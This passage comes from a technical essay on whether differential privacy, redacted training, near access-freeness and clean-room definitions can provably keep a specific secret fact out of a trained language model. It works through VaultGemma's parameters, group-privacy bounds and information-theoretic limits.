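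The noise harms the model. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that the results are very sensitive to the clipping limit, noise, learning rate and batch size. The main way to reduce the harm from noise is to use a huge batch. The noise Z does not grow with the number of records in the sum, so dividing by a larger batch size B leaves less noise in the average.

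Google used this remedy for VaultGemma, an openly released model with a billion weights that it trained with DP-SGD from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences per batch and σ = 0.61. The accountant gave ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the post announcing the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise using a much smaller model and a much larger batch than usual when training this way.

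The team reused the tokenizer of earlier Gemma models, which Google had built without differential privacy. The guarantee covers what training did to the weights, so it doesn't rule out the vocabulary leak described in the previous section.

Some developers apply DP-SGD only during fine-tuning. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model still contains whatever it memorized in ordinary pre-training. If the archive documents were in the pre-training corpus, private fine-tuning on other text would not limit what those documents contributed to the model.

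### What counts as one record

The definition protects "one record", and the developer has to decide what counts as a record. In a medical database, the natural choice is one patient's row. In a corpus, it could be a token, a sentence, a document, or everything one person wrote. The same ε gives very different protection in these cases. If a record is one token, the guarantee limits the effect of changing a single token in one archive document, but the rest of the document still reveals the town.

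VaultGemma treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. Before training, software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Sinha and McKenna call the sequence a natural choice for such a mixture, but recommend protecting users instead when the developer knows who contributed what. If two short documents about the archive land in the same sequence, the guarantee covers them as one record. A long document that mentions the town throughout may fill five sequences and count as five records.

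Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that no choice of record fits the way people share secrets. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies by asking about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news. A guarantee for single sentences is too weak, since deleting one sentence leaves the others. A guarantee for everything Alice wrote is too weak because Bob's messages also reveal the secret. Extending the guarantee to every conversation Alice took part in still omits the one between Bob and Charlie. Even a careful search might miss Bob's question, because it never mentions a divorce.

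Brown and colleagues would ideally want to protect a whole secret. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) says this "secret-level" protection would require training to give nearly the same results if someone arbitrarily changed every example that contains the secret. The archive's 200 documents would then count as a single record. But the developer would need to know which documents contain the secret, and differential privacy is attractive mainly because it doesn't require that knowledge. Brown and colleagues conclude that a secret in ordinary language has no clear boundary on which to base a definition.

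### When several records name the town

If the secret spans k protected records, the guarantee for one record implies a weaker guarantee for all k together. This is called group privacy, and it follows from applying the definition k times.

Suppose k sequences name the town. Let p₀ be the probability that a model trained on all of them names it when asked, p₁ the probability after one of the sequences has been blanked out, and so on up to p_k, when all k are blank. VaultGemma's accountant compares corpora in exactly this way, with a sequence present or blank. The definition gives p₀ ≤ e^ε p₁ + δ and p₁ ≤ e^ε p₂ + δ. Putting the second into the first,

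p₀ ≤ e^ε (e^ε p₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) p₂ + (1 + e^ε) δ.

Continuing to p_k gives

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) p_k + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) δ.

The bracket has k terms and the last is the largest, so the second part is at most k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. Thus ε grows to kε, and δ grows to at most this bound.

Here p_k belongs to the reference model. Suppose that the developer has also removed the distances, so the reference model can only guess and names the right town one time in 1,000. VaultGemma's ε and δ then give these limits:

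| Sequences that name the town | Factor e^(kε) | Second part, from δ | Highest possible chance of naming the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.007 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.055 |
| 3 | 403 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | No limit (the formula gives 2.98) |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | No limit |

For four or more sequences, the formula's upper bound on the probability is above 1, so it restricts nothing. Applying the same inequality to the opposite event, that the model does *not* name the town, gives a slightly better bound, but for four sequences it only limits the chance of naming the town to below 0.9997.

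A single document can account for four records, because the guarantee counts each copy separately. VaultGemma's training mixture drew more heavily on the better sources, so the same document could enter up to seven times. Documents from most sources entered fewer than three times, which would leave a limit of 0.055 for a short document, but one from a favoured source could be repeated often enough that the guarantee no longer limits its effect.

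The formula also gives the ε a developer would need. If the reference model has a 0.1% chance of naming the town and the developer wants to keep the chance below 1%, then e^(kε) can be at most 10, ignoring δ, so ε can be at most 2.3/k. For the ten documents that the filter missed, each in one sequence, the limit is 0.23. For all 200, it is 0.0115, which would take far more noise or far larger batches than VaultGemma used. Filtering and differential privacy therefore work well together, because every document the filter catches reduces k.

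All of these limits are relative to the reference model. If the distances stay in the corpus and the reference model can use them to name the town 30% of the time, a single extra sequence could raise the chance to as much as 91% without violating VaultGemma's guarantee. No value of ε brings that limit below 30%, because differential privacy only limits how much a document adds to what the others already imply.

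Brown and colleagues object to the growth of kε itself because secrets can be widely shared. The growth fits the intuition that information in many records is probably common knowledge, which fails for such secrets. More than 300 journalists wrote to each other about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing. If a model had been trained on their emails with a guarantee for each person, there would have been almost no provable limit on what it learned about the leak. The developer also can't easily calculate k, since nobody knows in advance how many people share a secret.

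### What VaultGemma remembers

The VaultGemma team tested for memorization by taking about a million samples from the training data, giving the model 50 tokens from each, and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had reproduced some of its training text, but they found no cases for VaultGemma. VaultGemma used the same data and much the same recipe as Gemma 2, which did memorize, so better filtering does not explain the difference.

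The test checks for long copied passages, though, and a model can give the name of a town without being able to recite any document that contains it. Sinha and McKenna go further, writing that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", and that if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. The first part goes somewhat beyond the proof, which allows one sequence to raise the chance of a correct answer sevenfold. For the town, even the raised chance is less than 1%.

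The loss in performance is clearest on tests of factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, while Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%. The 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2, a much older model, scored 6.0%. VaultGemma came much closer to Gemma 3 on a test of everyday social reasoning, scoring 46.2% against 49.3%. The noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training. But this pattern is expected if differential privacy mainly prevents a model from picking up details that few documents mention.

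In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared the models on open-ended writing. They had each model write a Wikipedia article from its title, then used software to measure the share of its claims that the real article supported. VaultGemma averaged 39.5% on science articles created after 2020, which it had very probably trained on. A Gemma 2 model with twice as many weights, trained on the same mixture of data, averaged 50.3%. GPT-2, which was too old to have seen any of these articles, reached 39.1%, about the same as VaultGemma.

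VaultGemma scored 43.2% on articles about AI products, compared with 27.7% for GPT-2. VaultGemma had evidently learned something about recent subjects, probably because so many web pages discuss them.

Models that fail to learn a fact this way usually make up an answer. Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, with an ε of 16 on a collection that included an article about AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind. The model described AlphaEvolve as a first-person shooter with a variety of weapons. The researchers found that the noise had spread GPT-J's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A model that hasn't learned the archive's town would probably name another town just as confidently.

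### How often a fact must recur

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it despite the noise. They invented facts about fictional places, such as the capital of "Zephyria", and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Some facts appeared once per pass and others 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

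Without noise, GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared only once per pass. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. With an ε of 13 or 6, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times. A second version of GPT-2, which started from random weights and had to learn English as well, needed 30 appearances per pass even with an ε of 1,311, which makes the privacy guarantee almost meaningless. It learned none of the facts at any stricter setting.

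These thresholds don't apply to a large corpus. The experiment used only 580 training examples, with five facts at each frequency, and batches of 64. VaultGemma has an ε of 2 and still answers some trivia questions, because its very large batches reduce the effect of the noise. A developer therefore can't tell from ε alone how often a fact must occur before the model learns it. That also depends on the noise, the batch size and the rest of the corpus.

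A rough calculation shows why rare facts get lost and common ones do not. VaultGemma's corpus has 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so in 100,000 batches training drew each sequence about four times. One sequence could push the sum of the gradients by at most 4C over the whole run. The random noise partly cancels, but after 100,000 steps its standard deviation in any one direction is 0.61 × √100,000 × C, or about 194C. Nearly 50 sequences would have to push in exactly the same direction at full strength to match the typical noise in that direction. If a million sequences contained the same fact, their combined push could be thousands of times larger than the noise.

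The calculation indicates only the scale, because it ignores changes in the step size and the way later batches correct earlier errors. But it does explain why no value of σ can be relied on to block the 200 archive documents and still let useful facts through. DP-SGD treats a dangerous fact and a harmless fact the same way if each has 200 mentions, so the developer can't block the dangerous fact without also losing the harmless one.

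### Noise fitted to the actual corpus

The definition of differential privacy covers every possible corpus and every possible record, including absurd ones, and DP-SGD needs enough noise for the worst of them. Xiao, Yang and Suh (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through Data-Specific Indistinguishability*, ask for less. Their condition concerns only the corpus that the developer actually has, U, and a list of reference corpora R₁, …, R_m, each of which leaves out something that the model should not depend on. Let F be the training procedure without noise. The developer adds noise e so that, for each i,

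D(F(U) + e ‖ F(Rᵢ) + e) ≤ γᵢ,

where D is a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and γᵢ is the limit chosen for that reference. Results in this form can be converted into an ε and a δ, which makes them easier to compare with ordinary differential privacy.

In each round of training, the developer computes the update from the full batch, then recomputes it without each protected item in turn. The differences are the directions in which the items influence the model. The developer adds noise only in those directions, whereas DP-SGD adds it to every weight. The developer also doesn't need to clip the gradients. Xiao and colleagues calculate that when every training example has its own reference corpus, the required noise is smaller than in DP-SGD by a factor of roughly √(d/n), for d weights and n examples. A billion weights and ten million examples would give a factor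 of 10. VaultGemma had more training sequences than weights, so by this formula the method would not have reduced the noise.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of small photographs. At an ε of 8, a small image classifier trained with it reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for DP-SGD and 91.7% for training without noise.

The two values of ε in this comparison do not have the same meaning. The noise depends on the data, so its shape may reveal something about them. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend the method for preventing memorization or protecting copyright, but not for keeping data confidential. The model in the comparison also isn't quite the reference model, because it trains without the protected item but receives noise calculated from the full corpus, which includes that item.

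A developer could avoid the growth of kε by treating all 200 archive documents as one item. That requires a complete list of the documents, and a developer with that list can get noninterference just by deleting the documents. The method is more useful when the developer wants to keep some benefit from the data. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an image generator that may learn a limited amount from each of ten painters.

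### Why tests look better than the proofs

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues added a sentence containing a "wizard's secret code" of six random digits to GPT-2's fine-tuning data. Random guessing gets at least four digits right about 0.13% of the time. With the code in the data once and an ε of 2, the proven upper limit on this success rate was about 1%, and the model's actual rate was 0.2%. They also measured how often the model could correctly continue a training passage for five tokens. The rate was 1.66% for a model that had never seen the passages and 2.05% for the protected model, while the proven upper limit was 12.3%.

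The difference is greater when the secret occurs more often. With ten copies of the code, kε is 20 and the proof gives no useful limit. Without noise, the fine-tuned model assigned the true code about 65,000 times the probability of a random one. With noise at an ε of 2, it assigned the true code about five times the probability. For the facts about fictional places, at an ε of 13, the formula for groups also gives no useful limit, even for a fact that appears once per pass, yet GPT-2 did not learn those that appeared 60 times.

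This is partly because the proof has to cover the worst case. It assumes that a record's gradient always reaches the full length C and points in the direction where it is easiest to detect, while gradients from ordinary text are often shorter and vary in direction. The accountant also adds up the privacy losses as if an observer could inspect the weights after every step, although someone who asks the finished model a question sees far less.

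The formula for groups loosens the bound further. VaultGemma's ε of 2 must hold except with a probability of about one in nine billion, so extremely unlucky training runs determine that value. For k sequences, the formula applies this nearly worst case k times in a row. By the rough calculation above, four sequences could push the weights by at most about 16C against noise of 194C, which suggests they would usually have little effect, yet the formula gives no limit for four.

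Brown and colleagues agree that the true leakage is often smaller than the proved limit, but they warn against treating a failed attack as a guarantee, because attacks keep improving. The tests with planted codes and fictional facts also covered only particular models, texts and questions. A developer who finds that ten copies of a secret leave almost no trace in one model has good reason to expect a similar result from a model trained the same way. But if all ten archive documents that slipped past the filter are in VaultGemma's corpus, the only limit the developer can prove for them is close to 100%.

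## Guarantees measured against a model that never saw the material

Differential privacy hides harmless facts along with dangerous ones. A developer who knows roughly what to keep out can aim for a narrower guarantee, under which the model learns freely from everything else but stays close to a model that never saw that material. Computer scientists have defined this kind of closeness for secrets that an imperfect filter tries to redact, and for copyright, to address the worry that a model will reproduce a protected book or picture.

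### Blacking out what the filter finds

Most of an email or a customer chat isn't confidential. In the sentence "My SSN is 123-45-6789", only the US social security number needs protection, and a model can harmlessly learn that customers sometimes type such numbers. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) therefore compares training on the real corpus with training on a copy in which a blank mask replaces the secret. The secret is (ε, δ)-confidential if the two results satisfy the differential privacy inequality. A pipeline that masks every secret achieves this with ε = δ = 0, even though the rest of each document can influence the model without limit.

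Their method, confidentially redacted training, allows for a filter that misses some secrets:

1. Software looks for repeated sentences and masks every occurrence after the first.
2. A filter masks the secrets it recognizes.
3. A second, far more suspicious filter flags any text that might still contain a secret. Flagged text and text with a mask go into a private set, and everything else into a public set.
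4. The model trains on the public set in the ordinary way and on the private set with DP-SGD, alternating between them.

The noise still protects a secret that gets past the first filter, as long as the second filter flags the text around it. The noise also harms the model less than in ordinary DP-SGD, because the model trains on the public set without it.

Zhao and colleagues worked out how the miss rate γ affects the guarantee. Suppose someone draws one secret at random, and some result, such as the model stating the secret, has probability p when a mask replaces it. If the filter catches the secret, the probability is still p. If the filter misses it, the probability is at most e^ε · p, ignoring δ. On average it is therefore at most

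(1 − γ) · p + γ · e^ε · p = (1 + γ(e^ε − 1)) · p.

The effective ε is log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)), the natural logarithm of the factor in front of p. With ε = 2 and a miss rate γ of 5%, the factor is 1.32 and the effective ε is about 0.28. The effective ε is 0.06 at a miss rate of 1% and 1.43 at 50%.

This is an average over secrets, taken before anyone knows which ones the filter missed. A secret that got through is protected only by the original ε of 2, and an attacker may well look for secrets in unusual wording, which filters are likely to miss. The share of secrets that escape both filters also adds to δ. If that share is 1%, δ is at least 0.01, so the guarantee allows one secret in 100 to leak completely.

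The average does not help with the archive, because the same secret occurs in 200 documents. If the filter misses each document independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that it catches all 200 is about 0.004%. It typically misses ten. If those ten are word-for-word copies, the first step leaves only one, so ε stays at 2 and the chance of naming the town is at most 0.7%, as it was for a single sequence in VaultGemma. If they are ten distinct paraphrases, the first step removes none, group privacy raises ε to 20, and the bound no longer limits the chance of naming the town. Keeping the bound below 1% at this noise level would require the filter to miss no more than one of the 200 documents, a miss rate of 0.5%.

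Zhao and colleagues tested redacted training by planting ten secrets in collections of customer dialogues, 20 times each. Each secret was "My ID is" followed by six random digits. They then trained small language models and checked how highly each model ranked the true number among the million possible ones. Masking alone protected the secrets when the filter was perfect, but they leaked badly once it began to miss some. An earlier method that adds noise only where the filter finds a secret did about as badly. Redacted training leaked almost nothing, even when the filter missed half the secrets. But the 20 copies of each secret were identical, and the software deletes identical sequences, so the models probably trained on only one copy of each. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ten paraphrases.

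### Staying close to a safe model

US copyright law treats a work as a copy only if its maker had access to the original and the two are substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a condition on a model's outputs. For each protected work C they assume a "safe" model that trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

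p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The same inequality holds for any set of outputs, such as all texts that closely resemble C. Each additional bit of k doubles the permitted probability.

One way to achieve this needs no noise. The developer splits the corpus into two halves, so that each protected work is in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. Call the two models q₁ and q₂. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1:

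p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x).

A passage that q₁ has memorized is very unlikely under q₂, so the minimum of the two probabilities is tiny. The minimum is never larger than either probability, so p is at most 1/Z times each of them, and k is log₂(1/Z). Z measures how much the two models overlap. In an example from Vyas and colleagues, each model outputs its own protected text half of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the other. Z is then 1/2, k is 1, and the combined model never outputs either text.

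If m documents contain the work, the developer needs to split the corpus into m + 1 parts to be sure that at least one part is free of it. Ten missed archive documents would require eleven models, each trained on an eleventh of the corpus. If the corpus were randomly split in half, each half would almost certainly contain some of the ten.

Another way is to sample from a model trained on everything and reject any output that is more than 2^k times as likely as under a safe model. Vyas and colleagues tried this on a collection of small photographs to which they had added many copies of two "copyrighted" ones. With k = 500, the procedure rejected 3.5% of the model's images, and neither of the two appeared among 2,000 samples. The proof allows an output to be up to about 2^501 times as likely as under the safe model. They estimate that a safe model would produce any particular photograph with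 a probability of around 2^−7680, so even after that increase the probability is below 2^−7000.

There is no such margin for the name of the archive's town, because a blind guess is right with probability 1/1,000, or about 2^−10. With k = 10, the guarantee allows the model to name the town every time.

Near access-freeness also gives no protection once the weights are public. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy the definition. In the two-halves method, anyone who has the weights can query q₁ alone.

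### Budgets and short answers

Training several models on parts of a corpus is expensive, so recent methods add a small safe model to an existing strong one. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method blends the two models' predictions, staying as close to the strong model as it can while a budget of k per token limits how far the blend moves from the safe model. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens, so a response of T tokens has a total budget of K = k · T. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the strong model and the safe one. With a 70-billion-weight strong model, it took about 1.1 times as long as running that model alone.

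The proof guarantees much less than these measurements suggest. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) shows that a budget of K bits guarantees nothing about an output whose surprisal is K or less. Surprisal is log₂(1/q), where q is the output's probability under the safe model. A setting that He and colleagues used allows about 4.3 bits per token, or 866 bits for a 200-token response. Vijayavallabh tested 758 passages of 64 tokens from protected works. Their median surprisal was about 295 bits, and the 866-bit budget exceeded the surprisal of every one. The town has a surprisal of 9.97 bits, which the budget for only three tokens exceeds.

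Anchored decoding also sets a looser limit, because it restricts the average divergence between the models instead of the largest ratio between their probabilities. With a limit of one bit, a 0.1% chance of naming the town can rise to 0.2% if the limit applies to the largest ratio, but to about 16% if it applies only to the average.

Vijayavallabh proposes drawing n complete answers from the safe model and letting any rule choose among them, even one that uses a dangerous model. Because the safe model must have produced the chosen answer, no answer's probability can exceed n times its probability under the safe model, whatever its length. With 64 draws, the budget is six bits. That makes reciting a protected 50-token passage practically impossible but allows up to a 6.4% chance of naming the town. A rule that picked the town whenever it appeared would come close to that limit, succeeding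 with probability 1 − 0.999^64, or 6.2%. In a test on TriviaQA, a six-bit budget left the guarantee empty for 35.4% of the questions, because the safe model already gave the right answer such a high probability that multiplying it by 64 set no useful limit.

The same test shows that staying close to a safe model can hurt performance. Choosing among the safe model's answers scored 19.0%, while anchored decoding reached 61.8%, but only with a budget so large that it served the strong model. A trivia answer and the name of the archive's town are both short, so a budget that lets the strong model supply the trivia answer will usually let it supply the town's name too.

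### Prompts that defeat the bound

Long works are not always safe either. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that the two-halves method can produce a model that recites its training data. The proof adds a lookup table to an ordinary model. If a prompt describes the ideas of a work in the training data, the model returns that work word for word, and otherwise it answers normally.

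The same thing can happen with the archive. Suppose all the documents that name the town are in the first half, and q₁ answers a question about it correctly with probability 1, while q₂ guesses evenly among the 1,000 towns. Every wrong town has probability zero under q₁, so its minimum is zero. The right town has a minimum of 0.001. Because it is the only answer left, rescaling raises its probability to 1, and the combined model names it every time.

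This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because k depends on the prompt. For this question, the overlap Z is 0.001 and k is 9.97 bits, exactly enough to permit the answer. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) describes the same weakness. Memorization creates sharp differences on a few tokens, which can make the bound too large to be meaningful.

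The failure requires q₁ to give the right town a probability very close to 1. If q₁ gives it 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other towns, the minimums for the wrong towns add up to 0.01, and the combined model names the right town only about 9% of the time.

Fixing k in advance for every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the limit applies to each answer separately. Cohen proves that for any k above zero, a model can satisfy the definition and still let a user reconstruct the whole training set. Suppose the safe model answers every question with a coin flip, and the developer's model answers question number i with the i-th binary digit of the town's number. Each answer is at most twice as likely as under the safe model, so k is 1, but ten questions reveal the town. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct digit at most about 54% of the time, but a user can still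 recover it by asking each question about 2,000 times and taking the more common answer.

Cohen built these models to fail, so they show what the definition permits, not what ordinary training produces. The practical evidence comes from Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who attacked image generators protected by a version of the rejection method. Cohen reports that prompting a model repeatedly with the original caption and keeping the closest image raised the copying rate from 0.40% to 13.64%, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially optimized prompts. Their version of the method fixed the share of outputs to keep instead of k, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply. The attackers also needed the original picture to recognize the closest copy. Someone looking for the archive has no such reference, but could ask many times and see which town comes up most often.

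### The clean room

Cohen's alternative takes its name from reverse engineering. A company gives its engineers a description of a rival's product but keeps the product itself out of the room, so that any resemblance in what they build is independent. The definition compares two worlds for a user who may send any number of prompts, bring in outside knowledge, and finally produce a text:

- In the clean room, the model trained on the data without a protected work c or anything derived from it. The user's chance of producing something substantially similar to c is at most β.
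- In the real world, the model trained on all the data. The user's chance of copying any protected work must be at most κ.

Training is (κ, β)-clean if, for every user who meets the first condition for every protected work, the second condition also holds. Cohen calls these users blameless, but whether a user qualifies depends only on probabilities. Someone who tries to extract the archive by questioning the model would qualify if the same questions would almost always fail in the clean room.

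Differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one document in it derives from any protected work. Taking out that work then changes at most one record, so the user's chance of copying it is at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works in the data, plus β for works outside it, gives

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The factor N makes this hard to satisfy. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 protected works and a negligible δ, accepting a 10% risk of copying requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ for this case, but the formula requires the smaller value. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, although nobody, including the user, can check this. A golden dataset of tens of thousands of items seems feasible to Cohen, but not one large enough for pre-training.

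The archive corpus is not golden, because 200 documents contain the same secret. If the developer removed all but one of them and trained with an ε of 2, the same 0.7% limit would apply, however many questions a user asked. The limit would still hold after the developer published the weights, unlike the guarantee from near access-freeness. The theorem would not apply if ten paraphrases remained in the corpus.

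### When the comparison model can find the archive

These calculations assumed that the comparison model could only guess. If it can use the distances to name the town 30% of the time, the proved limits rise, as they did for differential privacy.

| Guarantee | Limit if the comparison model is right 0.1% of the time | Limit if it is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted training, one random secret, ε = 2, miss rate 5% | 0.13% | 40% |
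| Redacted training, ten missed paraphrases, ε = 20 | None | None |
| Near access-freeness, k = 1, one answer | 0.2% | 60% |
| Clean room, one remaining document, ε = 2 | 0.7% | 91% |

Even a perfect filter or a k of zero would leave the limit at 30%.

For copyright this is the right result. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other, and the law protects only the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Vyas and colleagues cite the US Copyright Office's rule that names and short phrases contain too little authorship to protect. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), mostly factual works have such thin protection that only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A model might therefore be able to rewrite all 200 archive documents in its own words, naming the town each time, without infringing any copyright. Cohen's framework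 even allows users to know a protected work's ideas in advance, which for an archive document would include the town.

The developer, by contrast, wants to keep the idea out in any wording. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, object to near access-freeness even for copyright, because it is no defence that a copier could have taken the same work from somewhere else. Their objection is stronger for the archive, because whoever digs up the town does the same damage whether the model learned its location from the excluded documents or worked it out from the distances.

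Near access-freeness does let the developer choose a different safe model. Vyas and colleagues suggest one trained only on data from before the protected work existed. If the safe model's training data predated any plan to bury the archive, it would contain neither the 200 documents nor the distances, so the model could name the town only by chance. Measured against that model, k = 1 would limit each answer to a 0.2% chance of naming the town, even if the strong model has learned which town it is. The guarantee would then cover the fact itself, but only while the strong model's weights stay private and users can't ask repeatedly. The strong model would also have to stay within one bit per answer of a model trained on nothing more recent than the archive, so it would lose most of its usefulness.

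## Why a guarantee about documents is not one about facts

A guarantee measured against the reference model can't rule out anything the reference model reveals. A short argument from information theory shows why, and gives the extra condition a developer would need.

### What the retained corpus allows

Write F for the target fact, R for the retained corpus and θ for the trained weights. The argument has three premises.

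1. An observer who doesn't know the fact is uncertain about it, so F can count as a random quantity. For the archive, F is the town, and the uncertainty H(F) is 9.97 bits.
2. The pipeline computes the weights from the retained corpus, some random numbers ω, and nothing else: θ = train(R, ω).
3. The random numbers have no connection to the fact or the corpus.

It follows that the weights can't tell anything more about F to someone who already has R, so I(F; θ | R) = 0. The information that R and θ together give about F can be split up in two ways:

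I(F; R) + I(F; θ | R) = I(F; θ) + I(F; R | θ).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

I(F; θ) ≤ I(F; R).

Training can lose information about the town but can't create any. This holds for every training method and for anything anyone later does with the weights alone.

The right-hand side depends only on the corpus. It is zero if R is independent of F, meaning that the retained text would be equally likely whatever the fact was. Otherwise the bound allows a leak, and a training method that memorized the corpus verbatim would leak the full amount. A particular method might lose the information, but the developer would have to prove that separately.

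Suppose each distance independently rules out nine-tenths of the towns, as if it revealed one digit of a three-digit number.

| Distances in the retained corpus | Towns left | I(F; R) in bits | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| One | 100 | 3.32 | 1% |
| Two | 10 | 6.64 | 10% |
| Three | 1 | 9.97 | 100% |

The developer can delete all 200 excluded documents, prove noninterference, and still have a corpus with enough information to locate the archive. Deleting most of the distances may not help either. If 3,000 documents give distances and the developer removes 99% of them, 30 remain, and three may be enough. An extra distance doesn't always add much information, since the distances from two neighbouring cities place the archive on nearly the same circle.

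For some facts the extra condition is realistic. Suppose a guard picks the archive's six-digit door code at random and only 12 documents mention it. Nothing else in the corpus depends on the code, so if the developer removes those 12 without leaving a trace, I(F; R) is zero, and a guarantee about the documents is also a guarantee about the fact. The same goes for passwords and encryption keys. The condition is less realistic for the location of a place, which its distances to other places can reveal, or the formula of a molecule, which follows from chemistry.

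### Secrets in harmless pieces

Even a perfect check of each document can miss a fact that two documents reveal together. For example, if towns are numbered from 0 to 999 and the archive is under town 417, one document could contain a random number, 802, and another could contain 219, the last three digits of 417 + 802. Whatever the town is, each number on its own is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, so each document has zero mutual information with F. Anyone who has both can subtract 802 from 219 modulo 1000 to recover the town, which gives them the full 9.97 bits.

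Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, used a version of this trick against a goal that the statistician Tore Dalenius had set in 1977. The goal was that nobody with access to a statistical database should learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Suppose the database gives the average heights of women by nationality, and someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can use the database to work out her height, even if it has no record of her.

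The general proof requires only that the database gives its users new information. An opponent who knows the data turns this information into a random-looking string r, uses r to scramble a secret y, and publishes the result. The published result is useless on its own, but anyone with access to the database can compute r and unscramble y. Dwork and Naor extended the proof to databases that give noisy answers, and showed that the attack takes little computing power. They concede that the opponent is "arguably contrived", but no useful database can rule out every such opponent.

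The same reasoning applies to a model. Even if I(F; θ) is zero, someone could publish a clue that identifies the town only when combined with a harmless fact stored in the model. If that fact is easy to look up elsewhere, the model adds little to the danger. But no useful model can come with a guarantee that its weights will never help anyone find the town, whatever else that person knows.

This result does not apply to encryption, because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. Dwork and Naor point out that with a database, the legitimate user and the attacker are the same person. Published weights have the same problem.

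Differential privacy was a response to this impossibility. It limits what one person's record adds, but deliberately allows everything the other records imply. In 2021, critics of the US Census Bureau reported that they could predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters as accurately from its differentially private data as from older data, and questioned whether the new system protected privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) with the example of smoking. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr. S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The studies may predate his birth, and they argued that calling this conclusion a breach of his privacy would "define science to be a privacy attack".

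*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises the same objection to comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a data release, because that comparison counts all learning as a violation. The comparison is right for the archive, however, because the developer wants nobody to learn the town from any document, whereas a census is meant to teach people about the population.

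### Causes and inferences

Security researchers had met the same gap in the 1980s. David Sutherland proposed a condition called nondeducibility, which Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, explains with possible worlds. List every way the system could run. The system is secure if nothing that an observer sees ever rules out any value of the secret. McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, writes this as a condition on every secret H and observation L that are possible on their own:

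p(H | L) > 0.

If H is the town and L is the weights, all 1,000 towns must stay possible whatever the weights are. A reference model that has stored even one distance fails this requirement, because that distance rules out 900 towns, but the model still satisfies noninterference.

Nondeducibility is too weak in another respect, because it ignores probabilities. If the weights make one town 99% likely and leave a tiny chance for each of the others, the model still passes, although it reveals about 9.8 of the 9.97 bits.

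McLean thought the condition measured the wrong thing, because a real breach requires causal influence as well as statistical dependence. For example, a system might copy each user's entry into a secret audit file and then into a public file. The public file always matches the secret one, so it reveals what the secret file contains. But the secret file has no influence on the public one, since both are copies of the user's entry.

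The dispute arose again over differential privacy. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) gives an example in which Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer also reveals something about Ada, so the results can expose more about her than ε seems to permit. Several researchers had concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records.

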